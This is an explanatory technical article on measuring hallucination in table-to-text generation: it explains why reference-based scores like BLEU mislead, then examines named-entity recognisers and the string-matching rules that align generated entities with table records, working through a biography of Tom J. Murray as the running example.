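# Measuring hallucination in table-to-text generation by matching named entities to table records

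## Tables, generated texts and unsupported content

Table-to-text generation is writing a short text from a table of facts. For instance, a program might turn a person's name, dates, birthplace and political party into a few sentences of biography. The sentences usually read well, but some contain information that the table does not support, which is called hallucination. A simple way to look for hallucination is to pick out the names, places and dates in the text and search the table for each of them. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) based two scores on this idea in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*. One measures how much of the table appears in the text, and the other measures how many of the text's names do not appear in the table.

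### The task

A table here is a set of records, each consisting of an attribute and its value, such as (place of birth, Jackson, Tennessee). Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, note that a full record would also name the thing it describes, but this is unnecessary when the whole table is about one person. Omitting a record from the text is not always a fault, because some tasks require every record to be mentioned and others only the important ones.

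One table in Liu and colleagues' test data has thirteen records about an American politician, Tom J. Murray. BART, a pretrained text generator from 2019, produced six sentences from it. Most of them restate Murray's dates, party, university and birthplace from the table. But the text also includes claims that his war service was in France, that he was at Democratic conventions in 1968 and 1969, and that he was buried in Oakwood Cemetery. None of this is in the table, and the burial place is wrong, since his grave is in Hollywood Cemetery. The text also omits one record, Murray's occupation as a district attorney.

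Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, note that the same kind of program also writes weather forecasts, reports of basketball games and captions for charts. Using GPT-5.1 as the judge, they counted 0.12 errors per text for GPT-4.1 on short tables from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and 0.45 for the open model Qwen3-32B. Neither model was trained for the task. On weather data, where a single input runs to thousands of tokens, the figures rose to 0.76 and 2.53. So the problem is now small on short tables about people but remains real on long inputs. Liu and colleagues measured hallucination rates for BART and its contemporaries, so their figures should not be taken as rates for current models.

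### Unfaithful and untrue

A text is faithful if its source supports everything it says, and factual if what it says is true in the world. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the source states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factual but unfaithful. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), some researchers take the source itself as the "fact", so the two words mean the same thing. The survey distinguishes them, following *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which studied news summaries rather than tables.

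Generated text can be unfaithful by contradicting the data or by adding content the data don't support. An invented biography of Marie Curie in *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) does both. The data give her birthplace as Warsaw, but the text gives it as Krakow. The text also mentions a move to Paris and a husband, Pierre Curie, which are true but unsupported by the data. A check that matches names treats the contradiction and the additions alike, because neither "Krakow" nor "Pierre Curie" appears in the data.

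Labels for this distinction vary. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues write "incorrect" and "extra", while Song and colleagues write "incorrect fact" and "not checkable". Maynez and colleagues used "intrinsic" for hallucinations that contradict or otherwise distort the source and "extrinsic" for those that add to it, and these terms were standard for some years. But *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for a model's failure to know or recall facts about the world, so plain words are safer.

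How bad an unsupported addition is depends on how often such additions are true and on what the text is for. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, says that they can often be accurate, but Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the additions in their machine-written summaries were wrong. Their summarisers date from 2020, and the pretrained one did better than the rest, so the share of true additions has probably grown since. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept an addition if it was true and improved the summary. Someone reading a medical record turned into prose would presumably be stricter.

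A check against the table can judge whether a text is faithful without settling whether it is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that judging factuality requires an outside authority on the facts, whereas judging faithfulness requires only the evidence the model was given. For a table, that evidence is a short list of strings, so the check can be simple. Because it uses only those strings, it also penalises a correct mention of Pierre Curie if his name is not in the table.

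### Why the reference text is a poor yardstick

Researchers usually score a generated text by comparing it with one that a person wrote. Datasets supply such a reference text for each table, and it is used for both training and scoring. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the generated text's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, a similar score from summarisation, also compares the generated text with the reference, and neither score uses the table.

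That would do no harm if people wrote the references from the tables, but often they did not. WikiBio, a widely used dataset, takes the fact box of a Wikipedia biography as the table and the article's first sentence as the reference, though the sentence's writer did not have to stick to the facts in the box. Perez-Beltrachini and Gardent (2017), in *Analysing Data-To-Text Generation Benchmarks*, manually checked 50 WikiBio pairs about astronauts and found none in which the text and table matched. Every text left something out, and 70% also added something. Dhingra and colleagues later had crowd workers judge a larger sample, and 62% of the references contained information that the table did not support. This figure is approximate, because the workers agreed only moderately about what a table supports. Professional writing has the same problem. Maynez and colleagues examined 500 BBC news summaries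 and found that 76.9% contained material that the article did not support.

Metrics that measure overlap with such a reference can reward the wrong text. Dhingra and colleagues show this with a table about a musician, Michael Dahlquist, whose reference sentence mentions "Silkworm", a name absent from the table. Suppose a system writes a correct sentence that omits Silkworm, because the table doesn't contain it, and includes a fact from the table that the reference lacks. Its BLEU and ROUGE scores fall both because the name is missing and because the added fact isn't in the reference.

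Dhingra and colleagues collected human preferences between pairs of texts for 1,100 WikiBio tables and compared them with the automatic scores. Across four quite different kinds of system, BLEU's correlation with the human ranking was 0.548. Across thirteen settings of a single system, which differed mostly in content and accuracy, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.407 and ROUGE's was minus 0.585, so a developer who tuned the system by ROUGE would tend to choose the worse versions. The judges also preferred that system's texts to the references, which makes the references a poor standard for scoring them.

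BLEU works fairly well when people wrote the references to fit the data. On WebNLG, one such dataset, it correlated at 0.775 with human ratings of meaning. The problem therefore lies mainly in the references. To address it, Dhingra and colleagues proposed PARENT, a score that compares a text with the table as well as the reference.

Liu and colleagues found the same problem on WikiPerson, the dataset they used to develop their own measure. They had three people mark every hallucinated word in 100 texts from each of four systems. BART, with standard training, had the highest BLEU score, 31.16, and the highest share of hallucinated words, 20.9%. The system with the lowest share, 8.1%, had a BLEU score of 17.12. A low BLEU score did not indicate faithfulness either, since the system with the lowest score, 7.67, had 15.3% hallucinated words. Length explains part of the BLEU gap between BART and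 the system with the fewest hallucinations, whose texts were about half as long, because BLEU penalizes short texts. But adding unsupported detail in the style of the reference can raise BLEU, so the score is no guide to faithfulness.

### Looking for names instead

If the reference is unreliable, the generated text can still be checked against the table. Comparing sentences with the table's strings is difficult because most of the words in a sentence ("graduated", "during", "served as") don't belong in a table, although names and dates do.

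Named-entity recognition (NER) software reads a text and marks each span that names a person, a place, an organisation, a date, an event or another type on a fixed list. Given a sentence about Murray's graduation from Union University in 1914, a recogniser should mark "Union University" as an organisation and "1914" as a date, but leave the verb unmarked. It does not consult the table or check whether Murray graduated. It outputs a list of spans with their types, which another procedure must then compare with the records. Liu and colleagues used a ready-made recogniser from Stanza, a free language-processing toolkit.

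### How WikiPerson came about

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Describing a Knowledge Base*, built the dataset from copies of Wikipedia and Wikidata made in April 2018. They matched each person's Wikidata table with the Wikipedia article about that person and used the article's hyperlinks to identify the entities it mentions. They then removed every table value that they could not find in the article, and every article sentence that contained no table value, including sentences that mentioned only entities absent from the table. The remaining sentences became the reference text, which is typically about four sentences long, compared with one in WikiBio.

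The pruning probably removed a substantial part of the tables. Wang and colleagues report that 51% of the attributes in English Wikipedia's infoboxes are not mentioned in the articles. Their own tables came from Wikidata, but the mismatch there is unlikely to be much smaller.

Liu and colleagues found that 99.3% of the table records in the training data have a match in the reference text. This high figure is expected, because Wang and colleagues had already removed the records without a match. It shows that the matching procedure recovers nearly all of the remaining records, but it is not evidence that encyclopedia writers cover what databases contain.

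The pruning was much coarser on the text side because it kept or removed whole sentences. A single table value is enough to keep a sentence, even if the table doesn't support the rest of it. Wang and colleagues print the entry for Silvi Jan, an Israeli footballer, whose table lists her clubs, date of birth, position, and matches and goals for the national team. In one reference sentence, she signs with Maccabi Holon and plays there until she retires in 2007. The sentence was kept because the club is in the table, although her retirement is not. Her return to the game in January 2009 also stayed in the reference because it was mentioned alongside another club from the table.

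Such unmatched entities are common in the reference texts. Liu and colleagues counted 0.096 per token, or between eight and nine in a reference of average length (88.3 tokens). Some of them will be matching failures rather than real additions, but the Silvi Jan entry suggests that many are genuine. A model trained on these references learns to mention nearly everything in the table and then to add to it. BART's output covered 98.3% of records and contained 0.099 unmatched entities per token. Liu and colleagues think the model gave Murray a false burial place because it had learned from its training texts to add such details, and not because it drew on any information about Murray.

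Another peculiarity of WikiPerson makes string matching easier. Its texts often repeat the table's wording, including the disambiguating brackets of Wikipedia page titles. The reference for Silvi Jan describes her as "a Forward (association football)", exactly as the table does, where a human writer would put "forward" or "striker". Most likely the builders replaced the visible text of each hyperlink with the title of the linked page. Models trained on these texts reproduce this kind of wording. BART called Murray a "Democratic Party (United States)" member, and another of Liu and colleagues' systems wrote of a "Norway politician". Finding a record in such a text can be as simple as searching for its value. In ordinary prose, which would use "Democrat" or "Norwegian", the same search would miss many records, so matching results from WikiPerson are closer to a best case than to a typical one.

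Papers also report different sizes for the dataset. The 2018 paper describes 100,000 people (and 6,216 animals, which later work on WikiPerson leaves aside), with an average of eight table entries and 70.9 words of text each. Liu and colleagues give 250,186 pairs of table and text for training, 30,487 for development and 29,982 for testing, or 310,655 in all. *Towards Faithful Neural Table-to-Text Generation with Content-Matching Constraints* (2020) gives the same three numbers and likewise credits Wang and colleagues. The proportions are close to the 80/10/10 split described in the 2018 paper, so Wang and colleagues most likely released a larger collection than the one they wrote about. The larger figures apply to Liu and colleagues' results. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 23.2 for their best model on people, while Liu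 and colleagues list 16.20 for Wang and colleagues' system.

### Recognise, match, count

A recogniser marks the entities in a text, and a few matching rules link them to table records by exact or partial string matches. An entity is aligned if it matches at least one record and unaligned otherwise. Liu and colleagues call unaligned entities hallucinated, which is a little too strong because the rules can miss a record that a careful reader would accept as support. Table coverage is the share of a table's records found in the text, averaged over all tables. The unaligned-entity rate is the number of unaligned entities divided by the number of tokens.

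BART's biography of Murray includes twelve of the thirteen table records, omitting only the one about the district attorney. "Union University" matches a record, but "France" and "Oakwood Cemetery" do not. Each of these two adds one to the count of unaligned entities if the recogniser has marked it.

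## Finding the entities in the text

The recogniser's mistakes feed directly into the hallucination count, though they have much less effect on table coverage.

### From tokens to labelled spans

A recogniser splits the text into tokens (words and punctuation marks) and gives each one a tag. In Stanza, B marks the first token of an entity, I a token in the middle, E the last token and S an entity of one token. O marks any token outside an entity. Stanford NLP's *Named Entity Recognition*, a page of Stanza's documentation, gives the example "Chris Manning teaches at Stanford University." "Chris" gets the tag B-PERSON, "Manning" E-PERSON, "Stanford" B-ORG and "University" E-ORG. The other tokens get O. Joining the tagged tokens gives two spans, a person and an organisation.

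*Stanza* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the software chooses the tags. It represents each word by a stored vector together with the output of two character-level language models, one running forwards through the text and the other backwards. A small neural network turns these into a score for every possible tag, and a final layer picks the best sequence of tags for the whole sentence. The software can therefore use context to tag "Jackson" as a person or a city. It also needs no list of known names, which matters here because a hallucinated name may not be on any list.

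### The eighteen types

Stanza's 18-type English model was trained on OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of texts with hand-labelled entities. According to Stanford NLP's *NER Models*, eleven of the types are persons, organisations, facilities (such as airports), countries and cities, other locations, products, events, works of art, laws, languages, and a combined type for nationalities and religious or political groups. The other seven are dates, times, percentages, sums of money, quantities, ordinal numbers and cardinal numbers.

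Liu and colleagues do not say which of Stanza's English models they ran, but the labels they list belong to OntoNotes. They allow partial matches only for the first nine types they list, from persons to groups, so a date or a number has to match a record exactly. They do not mention excluding any type from the hallucination count, so an unmatched number presumably counts too. That would make the measure rather strict. In "the first of two sons", a recogniser should mark "first" as an ordinal and "two" as a cardinal, and both would count as hallucinated unless the table contained them.

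### Occupations and other common nouns

Murray's table gives his occupation as "District attorney", which fits none of the 18 types. It is a common noun, so the recogniser should leave it unmarked, along with "politician" and "delegate". If BART had written that Murray was a surgeon, the unaligned-entity rate would not have changed. An invented illness or musical instrument would not change it either.

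This gap depends partly on which types the labellers chose. Stanza's Kazakh model has a type for positions, and its Marathi model has one for designations. Users can also run two models together. In one of Stanford NLP's examples, the OntoNotes model marks the people and the university in a sentence but not "hip arthritis", which a second model trained on disease names marks.

A more flexible option is a recogniser that takes the names of the types as input, so that a user can add "occupation" to the list. GLiNER is a family of small models that work this way. *The Million-Label NER* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that encodes the type names separately from the text, which keeps it fast even with thousands of types. The model may not recognise an added type well, but a recogniser limited to the OntoNotes types will always miss an invented profession.

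### How accurate recognisers are

The usual score for a recogniser is F1, which combines precision (the share of marked spans that are correct) and recall (the share of true entities that it marks). A span normally counts as correct only if its boundaries and type are both right. In *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026) compared language models they had fine-tuned for the task with older recognisers and with published results for GPT-3, which was prompted but not fine-tuned. The table shows some of their scores beside those for Stanza, GLiNER and the transformer model of spaCy, another free language toolkit.

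| Recogniser | Test set | F1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanza | OntoNotes, test part | 88.8 | Qi and colleagues, March 2020 |
| spaCy transformer model | OntoNotes, development part | 89.8 | spaCy, for a 2020 model |
| LLaMA3.1-8B, fine-tuned | OntoNotes, test part | 91.3 | Zhan and colleagues, January 2026 |
| GPT-3, prompted with examples | OntoNotes | 82.2 | Zhan and colleagues, January 2026 |
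| GLiNER bi-encoder, large | OntoNotes | 32.5 | Stepanov and colleagues, February 2026 |
| GLiNER bi-encoder, large | WikiNeural | 76.6 | Stepanov and colleagues, February 2026 |

Recognisers trained on OntoNotes have improved only slightly since Liu and colleagues did their work. The highest OntoNotes score that Zhan and colleagues list, 92.07, belongs to a model from 2020. *Annotation Errors and NER* (2024) reports many labelling mistakes in OntoNotes, so some of the remaining errors are in the test data, and a difference of one point between two recognisers means little. The model card for spaCy's transformer model lists a precision of 90.08 and a recall of 90.30, so the model misses entities about as often as it marks wrong ones.

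Stepanov and colleagues tested GLiNER without training it on any of the test sets, so it had only the type names to go on. It scored low on OntoNotes but much higher on WikiNeural, which consists of Wikipedia text with a few broad types. Much of the shortfall on OntoNotes probably comes from mismatches with that dataset's detailed conventions about what to mark and how to label it. The WikiNeural score is likely the better guide for biographies like those in WikiPerson.

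Prompted language models are not clearly better than these small models. *GLiNER2* (2025) reports an F1 of 59.0 on CrossNER, which covers five specialist subjects, and says this is close to GPT-4o's score. Stepanov and colleagues' large model averages 67.0 on the same five subjects. GPT-3 and GPT-4o are now old, and a current model would probably do better. The output format also matters. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned models averaged 90.2 on OntoNotes when they marked entities with brackets inside the sentence, but only 46.2 when they had to give each entity's character positions.

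Small recognisers also need little computing power. At the speeds Qi and colleagues measured, Stanza would take about seven minutes on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card, or about two hours on an ordinary processor, to tag BART's output for the whole WikiPerson test set (roughly 2.4 million tokens).

### Where recognisers fail

When a recogniser misses an entity, the hallucination count falls if the table doesn't support that entity and is otherwise unaffected. Zhan and colleagues sorted the errors of two recognisers on CoNLL2003, a set of news articles with four entity types. Omissions made up 45.5% of the errors of BERT-MRC, a recogniser from 2020, and 13.7% of those of the fine-tuned LLaMA3.1-8B. BERT-MRC failed to mark the name Marcello Cuttitta, for example. Marking spans that contained no entity accounted for 25.2% of LLaMA's errors and 11.1% of BERT-MRC's. The two have similar F1 scores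 (93.85 and 93.04), but BERT-MRC would tend to give lower hallucination counts than LLaMA. Zhan and colleagues found no cases of LLaMA listing names that were not in the text, which is another error a language model could make.

If a recogniser marks the wrong boundaries for a name, a correct name can be counted as a hallucination. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the footballer Jocelyn Angloma, in which a recogniser might mark "defender Jocelyn Angloma" or only "Angloma". Under Liu and colleagues' partial matching, "Angloma" would still match a record containing the full name, but "defender Jocelyn Angloma" would not, because the record lacks the word "defender". Boundaries can also change the number of entities. BART generated a statement that Murray was at conventions "in 1968 and 1969", which adds two entities to the count if the recogniser marks each year separately,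 but only one if it marks the whole phrase as a date.

Type errors do less harm, because the count doesn't depend on whether an entity is a place or an organisation. They made up 29.0% of BERT-MRC's errors and 38.2% of LLaMA's, so F1 somewhat understates how useful a recogniser is for this purpose. A wrong type matters mainly when it rules out a partial match. For example, if a table lists the book "1984 (novel)" and the text mentions "1984", the mention matches when the recogniser labels it a work of art but counts as hallucinated when it is labelled a date.

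Names are harder to find in lower-cased text, since capital letters are one of the main signs of a name in English. In the generated texts that Liu and colleagues print, every sentence after the first starts in lower case, as in "murray was born in". Names inside the sentence keep their capitals, so this affects only names that open these later sentences. In a biography, that name is usually the subject's, which is in the table, so missing it does not affect the hallucination count. If a system lower-cased all its output, it would be sensible to restore the capitals before running the recogniser.

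Accuracy is also lower in specialist domains. On GENIA, a set of molecular biology texts, the best of Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuned language models reached 79.7, about four points below BERT-MRC. Without special training, GLiNER's scores vary much more between domains. Stepanov and colleagues report between 68.5 and 73.0 on bc5cdr, which covers chemicals and diseases, but less than 25 on FabNER, which covers manufacturing. Someone checking reports generated from factory data would therefore miss a large share of the invented terms unless they trained a recogniser for that field.

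For other languages, the list of entity types can matter more than the F1 score. Stanford NLP reports an F1 of 79.2 for Stanza's Chinese OntoNotes model, compared with 88.8 for the English one. The Arabic model scores 74.3 and the French one 92.9, but these two have only four types: persons, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names. Neither has a type for dates, so an invented date of birth in a French biography would normally go uncounted.

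### How the errors change the count

Suppose a set of texts contains 100 hallucinated entities, and the matching step makes no mistakes. The recogniser finds 90 of them. It also marks 10 spurious spans, which are ordinary words that it has mistaken for names and that match no record. The count is 90 + 10 = 100, which is exactly right even though the recogniser has made 20 errors. In general:

count = (recall on hallucinated entities × number of hallucinated entities) + spurious unmatched spans

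The total is right here only because the two kinds of error happen to cancel. A recogniser that found 80 of the entities and marked 2 spurious spans would give a total of 82, while one that found 97 and marked 25 would give 122. The second total is almost 50% higher for the same texts, so rates from different recognisers are not comparable. Even when the errors cancel in the total, some texts with a hallucination will appear clean, and some clean texts will appear to contain one.

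Spurious spans distort the count more when the generator hallucinates less. Suppose a second system produces texts of the same length with only 10 hallucinated entities. The same recogniser finds 9 of them and probably still marks about 10 spurious spans, since these come from the ordinary words in the text. The count is then about 19. The second system has 90% fewer hallucinations than the first, but the measured reduction is about 81%. The ranking is still correct, but the second system's measured count is nearly twice its true count.

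Liu and colleagues' results suggest that spurious spans were not a serious problem for them. The system with the lowest share of hallucinated words in their human evaluation had only 0.006 unaligned entities per token, or about one for every four texts. That figure includes spurious spans, so they must have been rare in its output. But its texts were short and stayed close to the table's wording, and a recogniser may make more mistakes on freer prose.

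### Why coverage depends less on the recogniser

A program can measure coverage by searching the text for each record's exact value, which needs no recogniser. This search would find "District attorney" if the text contained it, although the recogniser would never mark the phrase. The recogniser helps only when the exact search fails, because the value may still partly match a recognised entity.

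Hallucinations cannot be listed in advance, because nobody knows what a model will invent, so the recogniser has to supply the candidates. If it marked nothing, the unaligned-entity rate would be zero for every text, however many inventions it contained, while coverage would lose only the records that need a partial match. Because the recogniser does not mark occupations, an invented occupation is not counted as a hallucination, although a correct one can still raise coverage.

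### Recognisers in 2026 papers

Several papers from 2026 count hallucinated entities in summaries, rewritten sentences or answers to questions, and most of them use spaCy. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, use its English transformer model to check summaries. They add hand-written search patterns for numbers and treat "2.5K" and "2,500" as the same number. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, use the English and Chinese transformer models to find out which types of entity language models get wrong most often. Error rates were especially high for numbers and dates, which is a reason to prefer a recogniser that marks them.

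Other papers give less detail. In *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification*, Lamelas (2026) looks for entities that appear in a rewritten sentence but not in the original, and names spaCy but not the spaCy model used. The choice matters because spaCy's large model without a transformer scores 85.5 on OntoNotes, about four points below the transformer model. In *Guaranteeing Knowledge Integration with Joint Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say only that their recogniser is based on BERT, a 2018 language model that underlies many recognisers. Without knowing which recogniser was used, other researchers cannot reproduce the paper's entity scores or safely compare them with their own.

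## Matching entities to table records

After the recogniser lists the entities in a text, a program checks which ones the table supports. It can miss a genuine match and count a correct name as a hallucination, or accept a false match and leave a real hallucination uncounted. Looser matching rules make the first error less common and the second more common.

### Exact and subsequence matching

Liu and colleagues use two rules, exact matching and subsequence matching. Written as a procedure, they amount to this:

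1. For each record, search the text for the record's value. If the same words appear, mark the record as covered.
2. For each entity, look for a record with exactly the same value. If there is one, mark the entity as aligned.
3. If there is none, and the entity belongs to one of nine types, remove stop words (such as "the" and "of") from the entity and from each record's value. If the entity's remaining words all occur in a record's value in the same order, mark the entity as aligned and the record as covered.
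4. Mark every other entity as unaligned.

The nine types are persons, nationalities and similar groups, facilities, organisations, countries and cities, other locations, products, events, and works of art. The other types, which include dates, numbers, laws and languages, need an exact match.

A subsequence keeps the words in order but may skip some, so "Tom Murray" matches the record "Tom J. Murray", while "Murray Tom" does not. Removing stop words matters because recognisers often include the article in a name. The entity "the United States Army" matches the record "United States Army" once "the" is removed.

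Liu and colleagues do not say which list of stop words they used or whether they ignored capitalization, and these details can change a result. Common English lists include the pronoun "I", so a program that ignores capitalization would shorten "World War I" to "World War". That is a subsequence of "World War II", so a text that named World War I would pass even if the table listed only World War II.

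### The Murray biography, entity by entity

The table below shows how the rules apply to BART's biography of Tom J. Murray, assuming a recogniser that marks every name and date correctly, treats "Jackson, Tennessee" as one place, and marks 1968 and 1969 separately.

| Entity in the text | Type | Matching record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom J. Murray | person | name | aligned, exact |
| August 1 1894 | date | date of birth | aligned, exact |
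| November 28 1971 (twice) | date | date of death | aligned, exact |
| United States | country | citizenship | aligned, exact |
| Democratic Party (United States) | organisation | political party | aligned, exact |
| U.S. House of Representatives | organisation | none | unaligned |
| Tennessee | state | place of birth | aligned, subsequence |
| World War I | event | conflict | aligned, exact |
| United States Army | organisation | military branch | aligned, exact |
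| France | country | none | unaligned |
| Union University | organisation | educated at | aligned, exact |
| 1914 | date | end time | aligned, exact |
| Murray | person | name | aligned, subsequence |
| Jackson, Tennessee | city | place of birth | aligned, exact |
| Democratic National Convention | event | instance of | aligned, exact |
| 1968 | date | none | unaligned |
| 1969 | date | none | unaligned |
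| Jackson (twice) | city | place of birth | aligned, subsequence |
| Oakwood Cemetery | facility | none | unaligned |

Of the 21 entities, 16 are aligned and five are unaligned. The House of Representatives counts as unaligned, whether or not Murray sat there, because it is absent from the table. The other four are also absent, so a careful reader judging only by the table would agree with all five labels.

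Exact matching finds all twelve covered records, including "Delegate", which the recogniser would not mark as an entity. Subsequence matching does not change coverage here, but it lowers the hallucination count from nine to five by aligning "Tennessee", "Murray" and both mentions of "Jackson". Texts often shorten a name after giving it in full, and a measure that allowed only exact matches would count many of these correct short forms as hallucinations.

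If the recogniser marked "U.S." separately from "House of Representatives", six entities would be unaligned, because "U.S." is not a subsequence of "United States". A match also doesn't depend on what the sentence claims. BART wrote that Murray died in Jackson, and "Jackson" is aligned only because the table lists it as his birthplace.

### Where the two rules fail

Dates cause many of the avoidable false alarms. Suppose the table gives Murray's date of birth as "August 1 1894" and a text says that he was born in 1894. The table supports this, but the two strings are not identical, so the year is unaligned. If the text gives no fuller date, the record for his birth also counts as missing. The same happens with "1 August 1894", and a strict program would even reject "August 1, 1894" because of the comma. Allowing partial matches for dates and numbers would solve this, but then the "1" in "1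 son" would match his date of birth.

Nationalities fail to match for a different reason. "American" and "United States" share no words, so neither rule can connect them. The reference text for the footballer Silvi Jan calls her "Israeli", while the table has "Israel". Wang and colleagues list among their system's remaining errors that it writes "Italy professional Association football player" instead of using "Italian". The ungrammatical version scores better under these matching rules, so a system that learned to write "Italian" would appear to hallucinate more and cover less of the table.

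Subsequence matching works in only one direction, since the entity has to fit inside the record. If a text spelled out Murray's middle name, the full name would not match "Tom J. Murray". This strictness is sometimes useful. Of the systems Liu and colleagues tested, the one with the fewest hallucinations generated the claim that Murray graduated "from the law department of Union University", but the table mentions no law department. If the recogniser marks the whole phrase as an organisation, the entity is correctly left unaligned. If it marks only "Union University", the metric misses the added law department. Liu and colleagues evidently overlooked it too, since they describe this text as free of hallucinated content.

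Short names can match the wrong record. Another of Liu and colleagues' systems wrote that Murray attended "Union University in Union, Tennessee", but the table lists no town called Union. If the recogniser marks "Union" and "Tennessee" separately, "Union" matches "Union University" and "Tennessee" matches "Jackson, Tennessee", so the invented town is not detected. If it marks "Union, Tennessee" as a single place, no single record contains both words, so the entity is unaligned. The rules do not require a place to match a place, though the recogniser's types would make this easy to check for some attributes.

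Exact matching can also give false positives when a value is short. Silvi Jan's table lists 22 matches for Israel. One of Wang and colleagues' early models wrote "born 22", which an exact search would count as a mention of those 22 matches. The risk grows with the size of the table, and in a table of basketball statistics with hundreds of numbers, almost any small number will match something.

### A matcher with more tools

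WebNLG stores its data as triples such as (Aleksandra Kovač, genre, soul music), with an entity at each end and a relation in the middle. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, built a matcher that combines five methods to look for a mention of each data entity in the text. An entity can be a date, a number or a musical genre as well as a name. Because the search starts from the data, it can also find common nouns such as "soul music".

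An entity linker is a program that connects a name in a text to an entry in a database. Faille and colleagues used one called REL, which returned entries in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They kept only links to entities in the input. Linking can connect quite different names for the same thing and use the surrounding words to choose between people who share a name. It also introduces the risk of a wrong link, which makes the program report an entity that the text does not mention.

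Faille and colleagues also ran the linker in reverse to look for hallucinations, by collecting linked names whose entries were not in the input. A linker can return only things that have an entry, so it is likely to miss a wholly invented person, though a recogniser might still mark the name. Garbled names are also hard to link, such as "Mr. millis" for the actor John Mills in one WebNLG output.

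The matcher also computes the edit distance between short word sequences from the text and each entity's name, which is the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Dividing by length gives a score between 0 (identical) and 1. Faille and colleagues accept scores up to 0.4, a limit they chose by experiment. Unlike the rules of Liu and colleagues, this method tolerates misspellings and small changes in word endings.

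However, a limit of 0.4 is loose. The next table applies it to some names from the examples above, ignoring capitalization and dividing by the length of the longer string. The records for 1968 and Hollywood Cemetery are hypothetical.

| In the text | In the table | Liu and colleagues' rules | Edit distance, limit 0.4 | Does the record support the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murray | Tom J. Murray | match | 0.54, no match | yes |
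| Israeli | Israel | no match | 0.14, match | yes |
| American | United States | no match | 0.85, no match | yes |
| 1894 | August 1 1894 | no match | 0.69, no match | yes |
| Union (a town) | Union University | match | 0.69, no match | no |
| 1969 | 1968 | no match | 0.25, match | no |
| Oakwood Cemetery | Hollywood Cemetery | no match | 0.22, match | no |

Edit distance removes the false match for "Union" but misses the surname on its own, which subsequence matching catches. It also accepts a year that is wrong by one digit. If Murray's table had listed his real burial place, Hollywood Cemetery, edit distance would have matched BART's "Oakwood Cemetery" to it. It helps with only some nationalities: "Israeli" is close enough to "Israel" to match, but "Italian", at a distance of 0.43 from "Italy", narrowly fails.

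*Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2024) includes an example of real output in which the matcher missed a distorted name. The input was about Nurhan Atasoy, who won the State Award for Superior Achievement. The generated text named "Guran Ataturk" as winner of the "State Award for Superior Excellence". Human annotators marked both names as distorted. The matcher reported the person as missing, since the two names are about 0.46 apart. It did not report the award, because at most 11 of its 36 characters had changed. A wrong word changes a smaller share of a long name than of a short one, so the matcher is more likely to miss it in a long name.

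Faille (2023), in *Data-Based Natural Language Generation*, describes the string matching procedure. The program lists every word sequence in the text, up to one word longer than the longest entity name, and computes its distance from every entity. It then takes the closest pair, records that sequence as a mention of the entity, and discards the sequence and any others that overlap it. It repeats this until no remaining pair is within a distance of 0.4. An entity can have several mentions, but each piece of text can match only one entity. In the Murray example, the entity "Union University" would match those two words at distance zero, so neither word could then match another record.

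**Synonyms.** Faille and colleagues compiled a dictionary of alternative names from DBpedia's aliases and from hand-written rules, mainly for places and quantities. A dictionary is the most direct way to match pairs such as "American" and "United States". It improved detection only slightly on WebNLG, perhaps because people wrote those texts while looking at the data and tended to reuse its wording. It would probably help more with encyclopedia prose. The main risk is an ambiguous alias, such as "Georgia", which is both a country and an American state, or "Jackson", which could be any of several cities.

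The evaluation may overstate how well the dictionary works, because during testing Faille and colleagues added entities that the matcher had missed in the test texts. This cannot have raised the scores much, since the dictionary made little difference, but anyone applying the matcher to a new subject should expect to write new dictionary entries.

**Pronouns.** The matcher uses Stanza to work out which name a pronoun refers to. Each WebNLG input describes one main entity, so the matcher assigns any pronoun that Stanza leaves unresolved to that entity. This would be correct for BART's biography, where all four uses of "he" refer to Murray, but it would fail if a sentence used "he" for his brother. It could also report the main entity as mentioned in a text that never names it.

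Resolving pronouns does not help measure the unaligned-entity rate, because a recogniser does not mark "he" as an entity, so a pronoun can never add to the number of unaligned entities. Resolving pronouns could improve coverage only by matching the record that contains the person's name, and a biography nearly always states that name in its opening words.

**Dates.** A software library converts the dates in both the data and the text to a common format, so "1986-04-15" in the WebNLG data would match "15th April 1986" in the text. Faille and colleagues also use the type information in the data to filter the results. Conversion can be ambiguous, since "03/04/1990" is in March for an American writer and in April for a British one. It also doesn't determine whether "1894" should match "August 1 1894". A sensible further rule would compare only the parts that both dates contain, accepting "1894"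 but still rejecting "August 2 1894".

When several of the methods match the same stretch of text, the matcher keeps the mention with the lowest edit distance, or the longest one if there is a tie.

### How well it finds mentions

Faille and colleagues tested the matcher on 25,173 WebNLG pairs in which Castro Ferreira and colleagues had marked every mention by hand. The marked mentions of Aleksandra Kovač, for instance, were her name, "her" and "she". The matcher had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.74.

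These figures are based on exact string matches. When Faille and colleagues accepted pairs up to 0.2 apart in edit distance, precision rose to 0.83 and recall to 0.82. So about a third of the apparent errors were small differences in where a mention begins or ends, which wouldn't matter for coverage. The remaining errors are substantial for texts that people wrote to match the data.
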